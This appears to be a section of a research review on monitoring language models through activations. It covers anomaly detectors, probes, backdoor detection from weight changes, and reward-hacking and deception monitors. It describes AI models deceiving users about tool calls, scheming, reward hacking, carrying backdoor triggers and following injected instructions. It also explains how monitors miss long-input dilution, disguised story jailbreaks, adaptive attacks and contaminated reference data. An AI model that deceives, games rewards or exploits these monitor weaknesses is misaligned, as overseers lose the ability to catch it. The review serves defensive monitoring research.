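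Contaminated reference data can also weaken several monitors at once. Q, T² and the Mahalanobis distance, for example, usually all depend on the same estimated mean and covariance. An SAE trained on the contaminated data might learn a latent for the contaminating event, and a monitor that records which latents are normally active would then treat the event as ordinary. The contamination would not affect a text classifier trained on separately labelled examples.

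## Have anomaly detectors on activations caught misbehaviour?

Anomaly detectors on activations can often tell harmful prompts from ordinary ones, but there is little evidence that they catch deception. The most direct comparison of dense and sparse detectors used models that had learned to follow a faulty rule. The sparse detector also failed on the tasks where the dense detector failed.

### Models trained to follow a faulty rule

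Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions as well as they could when the prompt named an "Alice-like" character, and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it named a "Bob-like" one. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, sentiment and other simple subjects. A detector had to recognise the Bob-like cases after seeing only Alice-like ones.

The original version of this test used two names, Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by detecting which name appeared. EleutherAI reports an average AUROC of 0.95 on that version. Johnston and colleagues used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. Their reference data used the easiest quarter of the questions and 4 of the Alice-like names, while the test used the hardest quarter and 12 other names from each group, so even the normal test cases differed from the reference data, as they would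 in real use.

The table shows AUROC on Llama, with scores combined across layers. The local outlier factor compares the density of the reference data around a new activation with the density around its nearest neighbours. The SAE score is the number of active latents that were never active on the reference data. The attribution score uses estimates of how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if each attention head's output were set to its average value.

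| Task | Mahalanobis | Local outlier factor | New SAE latents | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.919 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Modular addition | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.912 |
| Squaring | 1.000 | 0.915 | 1.000 | 0.941 |
| City populations | 0.491 | 0.581 | 0.481 | 0.479 |
| Sentiment | 0.541 | 0.488 | 0.454 | 0.659 |
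| Hemispheres | 0.517 | 0.583 | 0.501 | 0.537 |
| Logical inference | 0.532 | 0.558 | 0.496 | 0.553 |
| Science questions | 0.365 | 0.572 | 0.455 | 0.410 |
| Average | 0.741 | 0.762 | 0.737 | 0.730 |

The averages are misleading because the detectors were excellent on arithmetic tasks and close to chance on almost all the others. Three of the failures don't count against the detectors, because Llama never learned the faulty rule for hemispheres, logical inference or science questions. Without those three tasks, the average rises to 0.86 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.85 for the SAE count and 0.84 for the local outlier factor.

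The detectors' real failures were on the city populations and sentiment tasks, where Llama did follow the faulty rule. In the population task, the right answer for Alice-like characters was unintentionally "true" on all the easy questions and "false" on all the hard ones. This imbalance may have hurt the detectors' performance, but the local outlier factor still reached 0.987 on Mistral, where the task had the same flaw.

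### Dense and sparse detectors failed together

Johnston and colleagues also checked whether different detectors did well on the same datasets and layers. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.99 with that of the SAE count and 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor, but only 0.60 with that of the attribution score. Hard tasks evidently stayed hard when the activations were rewritten as SAE latents.

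This is a good reason to doubt that a dense and a sparse score will automatically catch the cases the other misses, but the 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares how well the detectors did on each task, not which cases they missed. Two detectors could each catch 80% of the bad cases on every task and still miss different ones.

The 0.99 and the 0.60 also come from different sets of tests, because SAEs were available for only two of Llama's layers. In the table above, the Mahalanobis distance correlates at 0.99 with the SAE count and 0.98 with the attribution score. The gap between arithmetic and the other tasks is so large that almost any two columns would be strongly correlated.

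Results on individual tasks are better evidence that attribution adds something. On Mistral's logical inference task, the attribution score reached 0.957, while the local outlier factor on activations scored 0.513. On Llama's sentiment task, a related score, which estimates how changes inside the model would affect a probe that predicts the model's answers, reached 0.741. Johnston and colleagues found several cases where activation scores did no better than chance and attribution did modestly better, and few cases of the reverse.

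Simple ways of combining activations and attributions didn't help. On Mistral, EleutherAI averaged the Mahalanobis scores from the two and got an AUROC of 0.843, compared with 0.871 for activations alone. An average weights a weak detector as heavily as a strong one, so a better way of combining them might have helped.

The experiment was also a poor test of the sparse half of a combined monitor. The SAE came from the base version of Llama, so it could not have learned a latent for a rule that only the fine-tuned version followed. Johnston and colleagues applied it to whole activations, never to a subspace residual. They did test how far each latent's strength was from its usual value, but this averaged 0.729, slightly worse than counting new latents.

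A more complex model of normal activations did no better. EleutherAI used a normalising flow, a network that learns to transform activations into a simple, known distribution. Scoring each activation by its probability under that distribution gave an average AUROC of 0.581. The flow was trained on the base model's activations, and EleutherAI suspects that the fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had moved the activations away from what the flow had learned. Applying the Mahalanobis distance to the transformed activations gave 0.737, almost the same as with raw activations.

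When EleutherAI measured the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral along only the top principal components, the average AUROC fell from 0.871 to 0.796. The discarded directions therefore held useful information, which a monitor that uses only the normal subspace would lose.

### How far apart the two groups must be

Detection depended heavily on how far the two kinds of case were from each other. Johnston and colleagues measured this separation as

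S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / tr Σ

where μ_A and μ_B are the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like cases, and tr Σ is the total variance over all directions. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's separation was lower than Mistral's, which helps explain its worse results.

A rough calculation gives a similar range. Suppose activations have 4,096 independent directions, each with a variance of 1. If S is 0.01, the two groups' averages are about 6.4 units apart, and a probe along the direction between them would separate the groups almost perfectly. But on normal data the squared Mahalanobis distance has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 91. The shift adds only 41 to that distance, so the AUROC is about 0.62. If S is 0.1, the shift adds 410 and the AUROC is above 0.99.

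In this example, a dictionary entry along the shift would solve the problem, because a value of 6.4 standard deviations stands out even among 4,096 coordinates. The SAE in the experiment probably had no such entry. An SAE trained on the fine-tuned model might have done better, but apparently nobody has tried that with these models.

A detector can also score highly by recognising the character without detecting the behaviour. Mistral failed to learn the faulty rule for modular addition, yet the local outlier factor separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.999. The detector must have responded to some other difference, perhaps the kind of name.

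Detectors also did about as well on questions where the faulty rule happens to give the right answer. For the Mahalanobis distance on Llama, the AUROC was 0.750 on those questions and 0.712 on the rest. The detector may have responded to the model reaching the same answer for a different reason, which is what Christiano wanted, but it may equally have responded to the name.

### Looking at many cases together

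The detectors so far judge each case as it arrives. Johnston and colleagues also tested detectors that could examine the whole unlabelled test set first. The best of them, called quantum entropy, works as follows:

1. It rescales the test activations with the reference covariance, so that every direction would have a variance of 1 if the test data were normal.
2. It finds the directions in which the rescaled test data vary most, since a group of similar anomalies would add variance there.
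3. It scores each case with a mixture of its Mahalanobis distance and its distance along the most variable direction.

On Mistral, quantum entropy raised the average AUROC to 0.936, from 0.816 for the Mahalanobis distance in the same paper. On Llama, the average rose from 0.741 to 0.791. Half of that gain came from the sentiment task, where quantum entropy scored 0.789. It scored only 0.538 on city populations.

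These figures probably overstate the benefit for real monitoring. Bob-like cases were common in the test set and all followed the same rule within each task, so they added a lot of variance in the same direction. A few deceptive replies among a million, each deceptive for a different reason, would add much less such variance.

EleutherAI considered the Llama results discouraging. Llama followed the faulty rules less firmly than Mistral did, which explains part of the difference. But Llama clearly followed the rule on the sentiment task, and activation detectors still missed this behaviour. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and made the work a lower priority.

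### Harmful and jailbroken prompts

Detectors have done better at recognising harmful prompts, which is an easier problem because the evidence is in the user's words and the model only has to represent what it has read. Their success is also easy to overestimate. Researchers often take harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, so a detector can score well by recognising a collection's topic or writing style.

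Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, describes LatentBiopsy, a detector that needs only 200 harmless prompts. It takes the activation at each prompt's last token and finds the leading principal component c. For a new activation x, it computes the angle

θ = arccos(x·c / ‖x‖)

and compares it with a Gaussian fitted to the angles of the harmless prompts. Angles that are unusually large or unusually small both raise the score.

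Llorente-Saguer tested a detector on two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 0.8 billion parameters. The harmful prompts were 520 requests from AdvBench, and the normal ones were 520 everyday instructions from Alpaca. The AUROC for separating the two sets was between 0.937 and 0.964. Removing the direction that the models use to refuse requests changed it by no more than 0.005, so the detector was not simply responding to an upcoming refusal.

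To test whether the detector was reacting to tone, Llorente-Saguer used 250 harmless prompts that sound aggressive. The detector separated these perfectly from the harmful prompts, with an AUROC of 1.000 on every version of both models. This rules out aggressive wording as the reason for the detector's success, but not other features of style. The harmful prompts had nearly identical angles, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05 radians, compared with 0.18 to 0.27 for normal prompts. Llorente-Saguer thinks this is most likely because AdvBench requests share a narrow sentence template. A detector that recognised only that template would also pass the aggressive-wording test.

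The false-alarm rate would also be high in use. The reported precision implies that catching 90% of the harmful prompts would mean flagging 7% to 13% of normal ones. Llorente-Saguer chose the layer using the harmful test prompts, although the best layer beat the worst by less than 0.08.

LatentBiopsy is still relevant to a combined monitor because it relies on the direction in which normal prompts vary most, and the Q-statistic discards a prompt's position along that direction. Harmful prompts had larger angles than normal in one Qwen family and smaller angles in the other, so a monitor would have to check for both unusually large and unusually small angles. Using two to four components instead of one lowered the AUROC by at least 0.033.

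*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) controlled for topic more directly. Many jailbreaks keep a harmful goal but present it differently, for instance as a scene in a film script. Farzam and colleagues had a language model rewrite prompts to change either the goal or the framing while keeping the other the same. They then trained a small network on these pairs to split an activation into goal features and framing features.

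The FrameShield detector is close to a classical PCA residual test. It fits a mean and covariance to the framing features of about 1,200 harmless prompts and rescales every direction to a variance of 1. It then discards the directions that held the first 80% of the variance and sums the squares of the remaining coordinates. The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of the matching chi-square distribution.

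FrameShield classified 58% to 82% of prompts correctly across eight models when it used each model's last layer. When Farzam and colleagues used harmful prompts to choose the layer, the range was 74% to 94%. The worst result, on Llama 2 7B, suggests that the theoretical threshold failed. If the test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the reported accuracy and F1 score imply that about four fifths of the harmless ones triggered an alarm, rather than the 5% the threshold allowed for.

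Goal and framing were only partly separated. On Llama 3 8B, differences in framing explained 22% of the variance in the framing features, and differences in goal explained 18%, so FrameShield could still respond to a prompt's goal. It also isn't purely an anomaly detector, because the network that supplies its features learned from jailbreak prompts as well as harmless ones.

A third detector, described in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), finds a prompt's nearest neighbours in a fixed set of harmless prompts and records how their ranking changes from layer to layer. An outlier detector fitted only on harmless prompts then looks for unusual sequences of rankings. On Llama 2 7B, the method caught 95% of jailbreaks, with false alarms on 5% of ordinary prompts and only 2% of harmless prompts designed to look malicious. On Vicuna 7B,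 it caught 85% of jailbreaks adapted to evade it. These results are the most encouraging of their kind because they include controls for both alarming language and adaptation.

Some work described as anomaly detection is supervised. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate classifier for each threat using labelled attacks, though *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* describes their method, hidden-state forensics, as abnormality detection. Their jailbreak classifier learned from 400 normal prompts and 400 attacks of four kinds, using activations from the layers where the two groups differed most.

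Average accuracy was 97% for jailbreaks. The fuller version of the classifier caught between 91% and 100% of jailbreaks from two collections it hadn't seen. However, every normal prompt in the jailbreak tests came from a single collection based on Alpaca, so a classifier that flagged anything unlike Alpaca would have done just as well. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their features could also support a detector fitted on normal data alone, but they did not test one.

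### Deception and other failures in conversations

A harmful prompt is weak evidence of whether the model is being honest. The backdoors described earlier are somewhat closer to deception because the behaviour is hidden, but the Mahalanobis distance detected them little better than chance when the trigger was a user's biography. Zhou and colleagues also tested false answers by attaching either a correct or a false answer to each question and training a classifier on the resulting activations.

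The fuller version of Zhou and colleagues' classifier averaged only 68% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where guessing would give 50%. It usually did much better on three other datasets that supplied background facts along with the question. They think this is because the false answers conflicted more visibly with those facts. The model was reading false answers written by someone else, which is different from deciding to lie.

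Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of anomaly detection on deceptive conversations, in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Existing guard models were trained on so many kinds of misbehaviour that it is hard to find a new kind to test them on. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own, on about 85,000 labelled conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. These included scheming, extreme flattery, jailbreaks and two kinds of deception about tools. In one, the assistant claims that a failed function call succeeded or that a missing function exists; in the other, it hides its use of a tool from the user.

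At a low false-alarm rate, the guard model alone caught an average of 39% of the new failures. Adding a Mahalanobis detector and a measure of how unlikely the text is under a language model raised this to 45%. This modest gain was larger than the gain from using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. These figures are averages over seven kinds of failure, so they do not show how much of the deception the monitors caught.

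Feng and colleagues also included harmless conversations translated into Swahili, to measure false alarms on text that is unfamiliar but not misaligned. They suggest adding such text to the training data so that it no longer looks unusual.

Even a good result on this benchmark would be little evidence that anomaly detectors can reveal a model's hidden intentions. The activations came from monitoring models that read finished conversations, so they reflect how unusual the text looks to those models. A deceptive model might have activations that don't occur in a model reading its text. Testing this would require cases of real deception with the deceiving model's activations recorded, and such cases are scarce.

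### Monitoring changes to the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (*Watch the Weights*, 2025) argue against using activations to look for unknown behaviours, because methods that learn directions from activations need examples in which the behaviour occurs. If an SAE's training data doesn't include a backdoor's trigger, nothing in training pushes it to learn a latent for that trigger.

Zhong and Raghunathan illustrate this with a model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. In their PCA, prompts with the trigger formed a separate group when the data included 313 of them, but not when it included only ten. They also cite a benchmark in which the F1 score of SAE latents fell from 0.702 to 0.239 when positive examples became rare. Part of such a fall occurs because F1 depends on how common positives are. A detector that catches 70% of positives and wrongly flags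 30% of negatives has an F1 score of 0.70 on balanced data, but about 0.04 when positives are 1% of cases.

Their objection is strong against SAEs and clustering but weaker against the Q-statistic and the Mahalanobis distance, which need no examples of the behaviour. However, those two scores cover every direction, so a small change in one direction is hard to detect. The weights can be used to choose which directions to monitor.

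Their method, WeightWatch, compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. For each of two matrices in every layer, it computes

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base = UΣVᵀ

and keeps the 20 columns of U with the largest singular values. These are the output directions that fine-tuning changed most. While the model runs, WeightWatch still reads activations, but only to measure their cosine similarity with these directions. It records the highest and lowest similarity seen so far along each one and flags any conversation in which a token falls outside the range.

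If the range for one direction comes from n − 1 normal conversations, the next normal conversation has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance that it triggers a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1% after about 256,000 conversations.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of backdoor and training method. In eight of them, WeightWatch flagged at least 93% of the replies to prompts with a trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal conversations. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. They think the trigger words, which included "OpenAI" and "2024", were so common in the normal conversations that they widened the accepted range. It did much better with other trigger words.

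The paper also compares WeightWatch with a simple baseline that measures the size of the difference between the two models' activations. On five models with backdoors, the baseline caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts at a 2% false-alarm rate, while WeightWatch caught at least 98.7%. The paper does not compare WeightWatch with a Mahalanobis or PCA residual detector, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from using the weights.

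After each alarm, WeightWatch widens the range to include the new value, so it may miss a second use of the same trigger. An operator would need to prevent this by updating the range only after someone has reviewed the alarm.

The method also detects only behaviour that fine-tuning introduced, and it works best when that behaviour accounts for a large part of the change. WeightWatch was less consistent on models trained to forget a subject, where it flagged between 36% and 95% of replies to questions about the forgotten material. Deception that a model learned gradually, alongside many useful skills, might not appear among the top 20 directions, but Zhong and Raghunathan did not test this case.

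## How well do supervised probes work, and what has deploying them taught?

Supervised probes detect many kinds of misuse about as well as a medium-sized language model that reads the text, and they take almost no compute to run. Google already uses them in Gemini. But they miss many cases of misuse when the false-alarm rate has to be low, and a probe that works on short prompts can fail almost completely on long ones.

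An anomaly-based monitor has to catch cases that a supervised probe misses, or work where nobody has labels. Where labels exist, classifiers trained on them are hard to outperform. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected individual neurons as detectors of harmful text without training. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

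### From token scores to one score

A linear probe gives each token t a score sₜ = θ·xₜ, but an alarm usually concerns a whole prompt or conversation, so the monitor has to pool the token scores into one. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compared six pooling methods, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, added several more. The table shows the main methods.

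| Pooling | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all sₜ |
| Last token | The final sₜ |
| Maximum | The largest sₜ |
| Attention | Σ aₜ(v·xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q·xⱼ) |
| Moving average | The largest Eₜ, where Eₜ = ½sₜ + ½Eₜ₋₁ |
| Rolling means | The largest average of sₜ over a fixed number of consecutive tokens |
| MultiMax | Σₕ maxₜ(vₕ·xₜ), a sum over several learned directions vₕ |

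Attention pooling learns a direction q that determines each token's weight and a direction v that determines its score. MultiMax learns several directions and takes only the highest-scoring token for each. In the Gemini versions of both, a small neural network transforms the activations first.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues built a probe to detect conversations in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. Because the probe classifies the situation rather than the quality of the answer, even a perfect version would flag both careful and reckless answers about chest pain.

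They trained it on text written by GPT-4o. Their first attempts relied too much on a few telltale words, so they had GPT-4o invent situations and then write messages for each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They removed messages with ambiguous stakes and those that a simple classifier could recognise from words such as "trivial".

The probe used activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. McKenzie and colleagues tested it on six other datasets, including medical records, posts about mental health and conversations involving software tools. GPT-4o labelled these too, and its labels agreed closely with a manual check. The team again left out ambiguous cases, so real traffic would probably be harder to classify.

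Attention pooling had the highest average AUROC on the development data, above 0.95, but the plain mean was nearly as good. Using only the last token did consistently worse. McKenzie and colleagues think this is because judging the stakes often depends on the whole conversation.

The probe was about as accurate as monitoring models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, at roughly a millionth of the computation, because Llama had already produced the activations. But at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. If one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, the probe's false alarms would outnumber its correct ones by about 23 to 1. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend the probe as a filter for further checks and advise against letting its alarms affect users directly.

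A little labelled data from the deployment setting helped considerably. Adding 32 such examples improved the probe's average AUROC, and with more it outperformed a prompted Llama 3.3 70B. The synthetic data was still useful alongside 256 real examples.

### Long inputs

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard to recognise because legitimate security work involves similar questions. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, made by attaching large amounts of code to a request.

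The table shows some of the results. In the "story" attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote a harmful request as part of a narrative. The overall error combines nine tests and weights a false alarm on everyday traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Story attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
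| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% | 5.4% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

A rough calculation shows why pooling matters. Suppose harmless tokens have independent scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attack consists of ten consecutive tokens that each score 4 higher. In a 500-token prompt, the attack raises the mean score by 1.8 times the standard deviation of that mean. In a 900,000-token prompt, it raises the mean by only 0.04 times the standard deviation, too little for any threshold on the mean to detect reliably.

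Attention pooling delays this dilution but doesn't prevent it. If each attack token gets 150 times the weight of a harmless one, the ten attack tokens together have 75% of the total weight in the short prompt but less than 0.2% in the long one.

Taking the maximum token score avoids dilution, but longer prompts give harmless tokens more chances to score highly. In the same example, a threshold of 4 would flag fewer than 2% of harmless short prompts but nearly every harmless long one. Averages over ten tokens have a standard deviation of 0.32, so a threshold of 2 on the highest ten-token average would catch nearly every attack at either length and almost never flag a harmless prompt. Real token scores are correlated, which makes averaging less effective than in this example.

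The rolling attention probe computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. Kramár and colleagues chose it for further experiments because it did significantly better than the older designs and gave more consistent results than a similar probe with a slightly lower error. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked slightly better but raised the cost of training 22-fold.

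They also searched for designs with AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score well. After about 2,500 attempts, it had independently produced designs resembling MultiMax. The best of these had an overall error of 2.5%, statistically indistinguishable from that of the rolling attention probe.

These findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The published tests cover only cyberattack prompts, so they don't show how well probes detect a harmful reply as the model writes it. The probes also remain weak against disguised requests. The rolling attention probe missed twice as many story attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt.

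### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade runs a monitor that needs little compute on every case, and one that needs more compute only where the first monitor's score is inconclusive. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model classifies the rest.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged about 8% of prompts, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The error bars are wide, so the cascade may not be more accurate than Flash. Kramár and colleagues estimate that one such cascade costs about a fiftieth as much to run as Flash.

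McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the language model the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two monitors' scores. For a given computing budget, this did better than either monitor alone, even when the language model was less accurate than the probe, so the two evidently make different mistakes.

The median rule suits a test set in which half the cases are high-stakes. But if only one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, a score near the median belongs to a typical harmless conversation, and the rule would waste the language model on clear cases. Choosing two thresholds from data avoids this problem.

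As with any two-stage check, attacks that score below the lower threshold never reach the language model. Disguised attacks are a particular concern because disguise can move a prompt's score out of the uncertain range.

A cascade can also do without a second model. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extended the linear probe to a polynomial,

s = w₀ + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ,

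where z is the prompt's average activation and k runs from 2 to the chosen degree. The monitor computes the linear part first and converts it to a probability. It adds the next power only if that probability is too close to 0.5 to decide.

On WildGuardMix, which includes many prompts written to evade safeguards, this cascade did about as well as the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters than a linear probe. For certain models and kinds of harmful prompt, the extra terms raised accuracy by up to 10%. But z is a plain average, so long inputs would presumably cause the same dilution.

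### Different kinds of deception

Deception has no recognisable subject, unlike a cyberattack request, because a model can deceive people about anything. Kramár and colleagues cite *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that probes can reliably detect deceptive intent. Later work casts doubt on whether one probe can do this for every kind of deception.

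*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes with different training data, layers and ways of pooling tokens. The wording of the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than any of the other choices. This suggests that the performance of deception probes depends heavily on how researchers prompt the model, which is worrying because an operator can't choose the circumstances in which a model will lie.

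The best single probe improved on the baseline's AUROC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception, using categories from research on human deception, raised the gain to 0.108. The paper also reports these gains as 5.5% and 20.5%, which suggests a weak baseline, with an AUROC probably near 0.6.

The larger gain is an upper bound, because the probe was chosen using the test results. Picking the highest-scoring of many probes also inflates the score by chance. If 20 equally good probes had measured AUROCs with a standard error of 0.03, the highest would exceed the true value by about 0.056 on average. Experiments on synthetic data are more encouraging, because targeted probes often beat the baseline when the type of deception was known in advance.

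*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* recommends matching probes to the kinds of deception an organisation expects. But the false alarms of separate probes add up, so running one for each kind would require stricter thresholds, and every probe would miss more. An anomaly detector should cover unexpected kinds of deception, which would still have no probe of their own.

### Reward hacking during a reply

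Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training while violating its purpose. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a monitor for it from a sparse autoencoder, PCA and a supervised classifier:

1. They fine-tuned two versions of a model, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking.
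2. They trained an SAE for each monitored layer on activations from both versions.
3. They compressed the SAE's latents with PCA and trained a logistic regression to tell which version had produced each token.
4. For a new reply, they averaged the resulting probabilities over tokens and layers, and flagged the reply if the average reached 0.5.

This monitor combines PCA with an SAE, as a dense-and-sparse design might, but it uses PCA to reduce the number of latents, not to remove a normal background. The SAE also had a better chance of success than the one Johnston and colleagues used in their anomaly tests, because it was trained partly on data from the misbehaving model.

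Wilhelm and colleagues tested the monitor on models that had not been used to train it, whose fine-tuning data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward hacking. The monitor's F1 score against GPT-4o's judgements of the replies ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 across versions of Falcon, Llama and Qwen with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its average probability also rose with the share of reward hacking in the data, although it levelled off somewhat for Qwen.

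However, if GPT-4o judged 80% of replies to be reward hacking, a monitor that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 0.89. The classifier was trained on labels for which version wrote each token, so it may partly respond to other effects of fine-tuning, such as a change of style.

When the models reasoned in writing before answering, the probability started high and declined in Llama but rose towards the end in Qwen. A monitor that checked only the beginning of the reasoning would suit Llama but not Qwen. Asking for written reasoning also raised the probability in some models whose data contained only 5% or 10% reward hacking, while it stayed low in the normal versions.

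### From a score to an alarm

A probe can rank cases well and still produce useless alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found an extreme example with AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides instructions for an AI agent in the text its tools return. An agent based on Qwen2.5 7B attempted each task ten times, and a probe predicted in which attempts the agent would follow the hidden instructions.

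The probe's AUROC over individual attempts was 0.922. Gao then grouped all ten attempts at each task into a case and set a threshold intended to raise an alarm on a safe attempt in at most 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. A threshold intended to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave 18.7%, so normal cases in the test evidently scored higher than those used to set the threshold.

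Ten attempts per task is a demanding test, and 38 cases fell just short of the 40 that Gao had required in advance. But the underlying problem applies to any monitor that checks the same task repeatedly. If each of n independent checks has a false-alarm rate p, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each check has a 5% false-positive rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during a task is 40% with ten checks and 64% with twenty. Keeping that chance at 5% over ten checks would require a false-positive rate of about 0.5% per check. Fewer tasks will have false alarms if the checks are correlated, but the builder has to measure whole tasks to find out how many.

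Setting the threshold also requires enough independent normal cases. Suppose a builder sets it at the highest score among m of them. The real false-alarm rate exceeds 5% only if all m score below the top 5% of normal cases, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. The builder therefore needs 59 cases to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, and 299 to be equally confident that it is at most 1%.

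In another benchmark, where the probe's AUROC was 0.874, Gao had only 23 independent normal cases for setting a threshold. Even a 10% limit would need 29, so the procedure set no threshold. Even with enough cases, a threshold set at the highest normal score may be above most of the bad cases' scores, and the probe would then miss those cases.

Gao got better results on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data and on a test of predicting refusals. Monitors that combined activations with observable information, such as the text, reached an AUROC of 0.957 on the high-stakes data and 0.935 on refusals. At the 5% setting, they caught 64% of high-stakes cases and 72% of refusals, so the task with the higher AUROC had the lower detection rate.

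### Whether activations add anything to the text

A model computes its activations from the text it reads, so a reader with unlimited ability, the same text and a copy of the model could in principle work out everything the activations contain. Gao writes this as I(Y; A | O) = 0, which means that the activations A give no further information about the outcome Y once everything observable, O, is known. Real monitors have limited ability, so activations can still help them. In two of Gao's four settings, activations substantially improved detection at low false-alarm rates.

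Other evidence is mixed. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) cites recent studies in which activations gave no consistent improvement over text alone. Its own experiments examine the narrower question of whether a monitor needs the activations from the run in which the behaviour occurred.

In one task, a model judged whether the writer of an online post was in the wrong, after the user had hinted at an answer. In the other, it decided whether to accept a software change, and the tool's output contained an instruction to accept it. Each question had two possible answers, and the model could not reason in writing. The monitor received only cases where the model gave the suggested answer, and had to detect whether the model would have answered differently without the suggestion.

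The monitor was a small set of extra weights that switched on after the conversation ended and read the model's stored internal state. Oldfield, Im and colleagues tested whether it could detect something absent from the text by adding or subtracting a random vector inside the model. The monitor could distinguish addition from subtraction.

They then trained separate monitors on altered versions of each conversation. One version paraphrased the input, another put the whole conversation into a single message without changing the words, and a third only added a system prompt saying that this was a replay. The same model processed all three versions, so its activations differed from those of the original run, but the monitors still had to predict what had happened in that run.

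Across four Qwen and Gemma models, the average AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 with the original activations and 0.95 to 0.97 with the better of the two versions that kept the exact words. Paraphrasing lowered it to between 0.87 and 0.91. Across all experiments, the original activations improved on the best altered version by at most 0.014.

The advantage was notably larger for inputs where a paraphrase would have changed the model's behaviour. In those cases the meaning of the text doesn't determine what the model will do, so the details of the original run matter more. A very simple internal measure, the gap between the model's scores for the two answers, also did well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. A monitor should beat that baseline before anyone credits it with finding something deeper.

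Every monitor in the experiment could use the same model's activations, so the small average advantage doesn't show that a separate text monitor would do just as well. The gains from McKenzie and colleagues' cascade are more direct evidence, and they support using activations alongside a text monitor, at least for problems visible in the text.

### Translating activations into text

Text monitors may become less effective as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without stating its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes monitoring activations more urgent.

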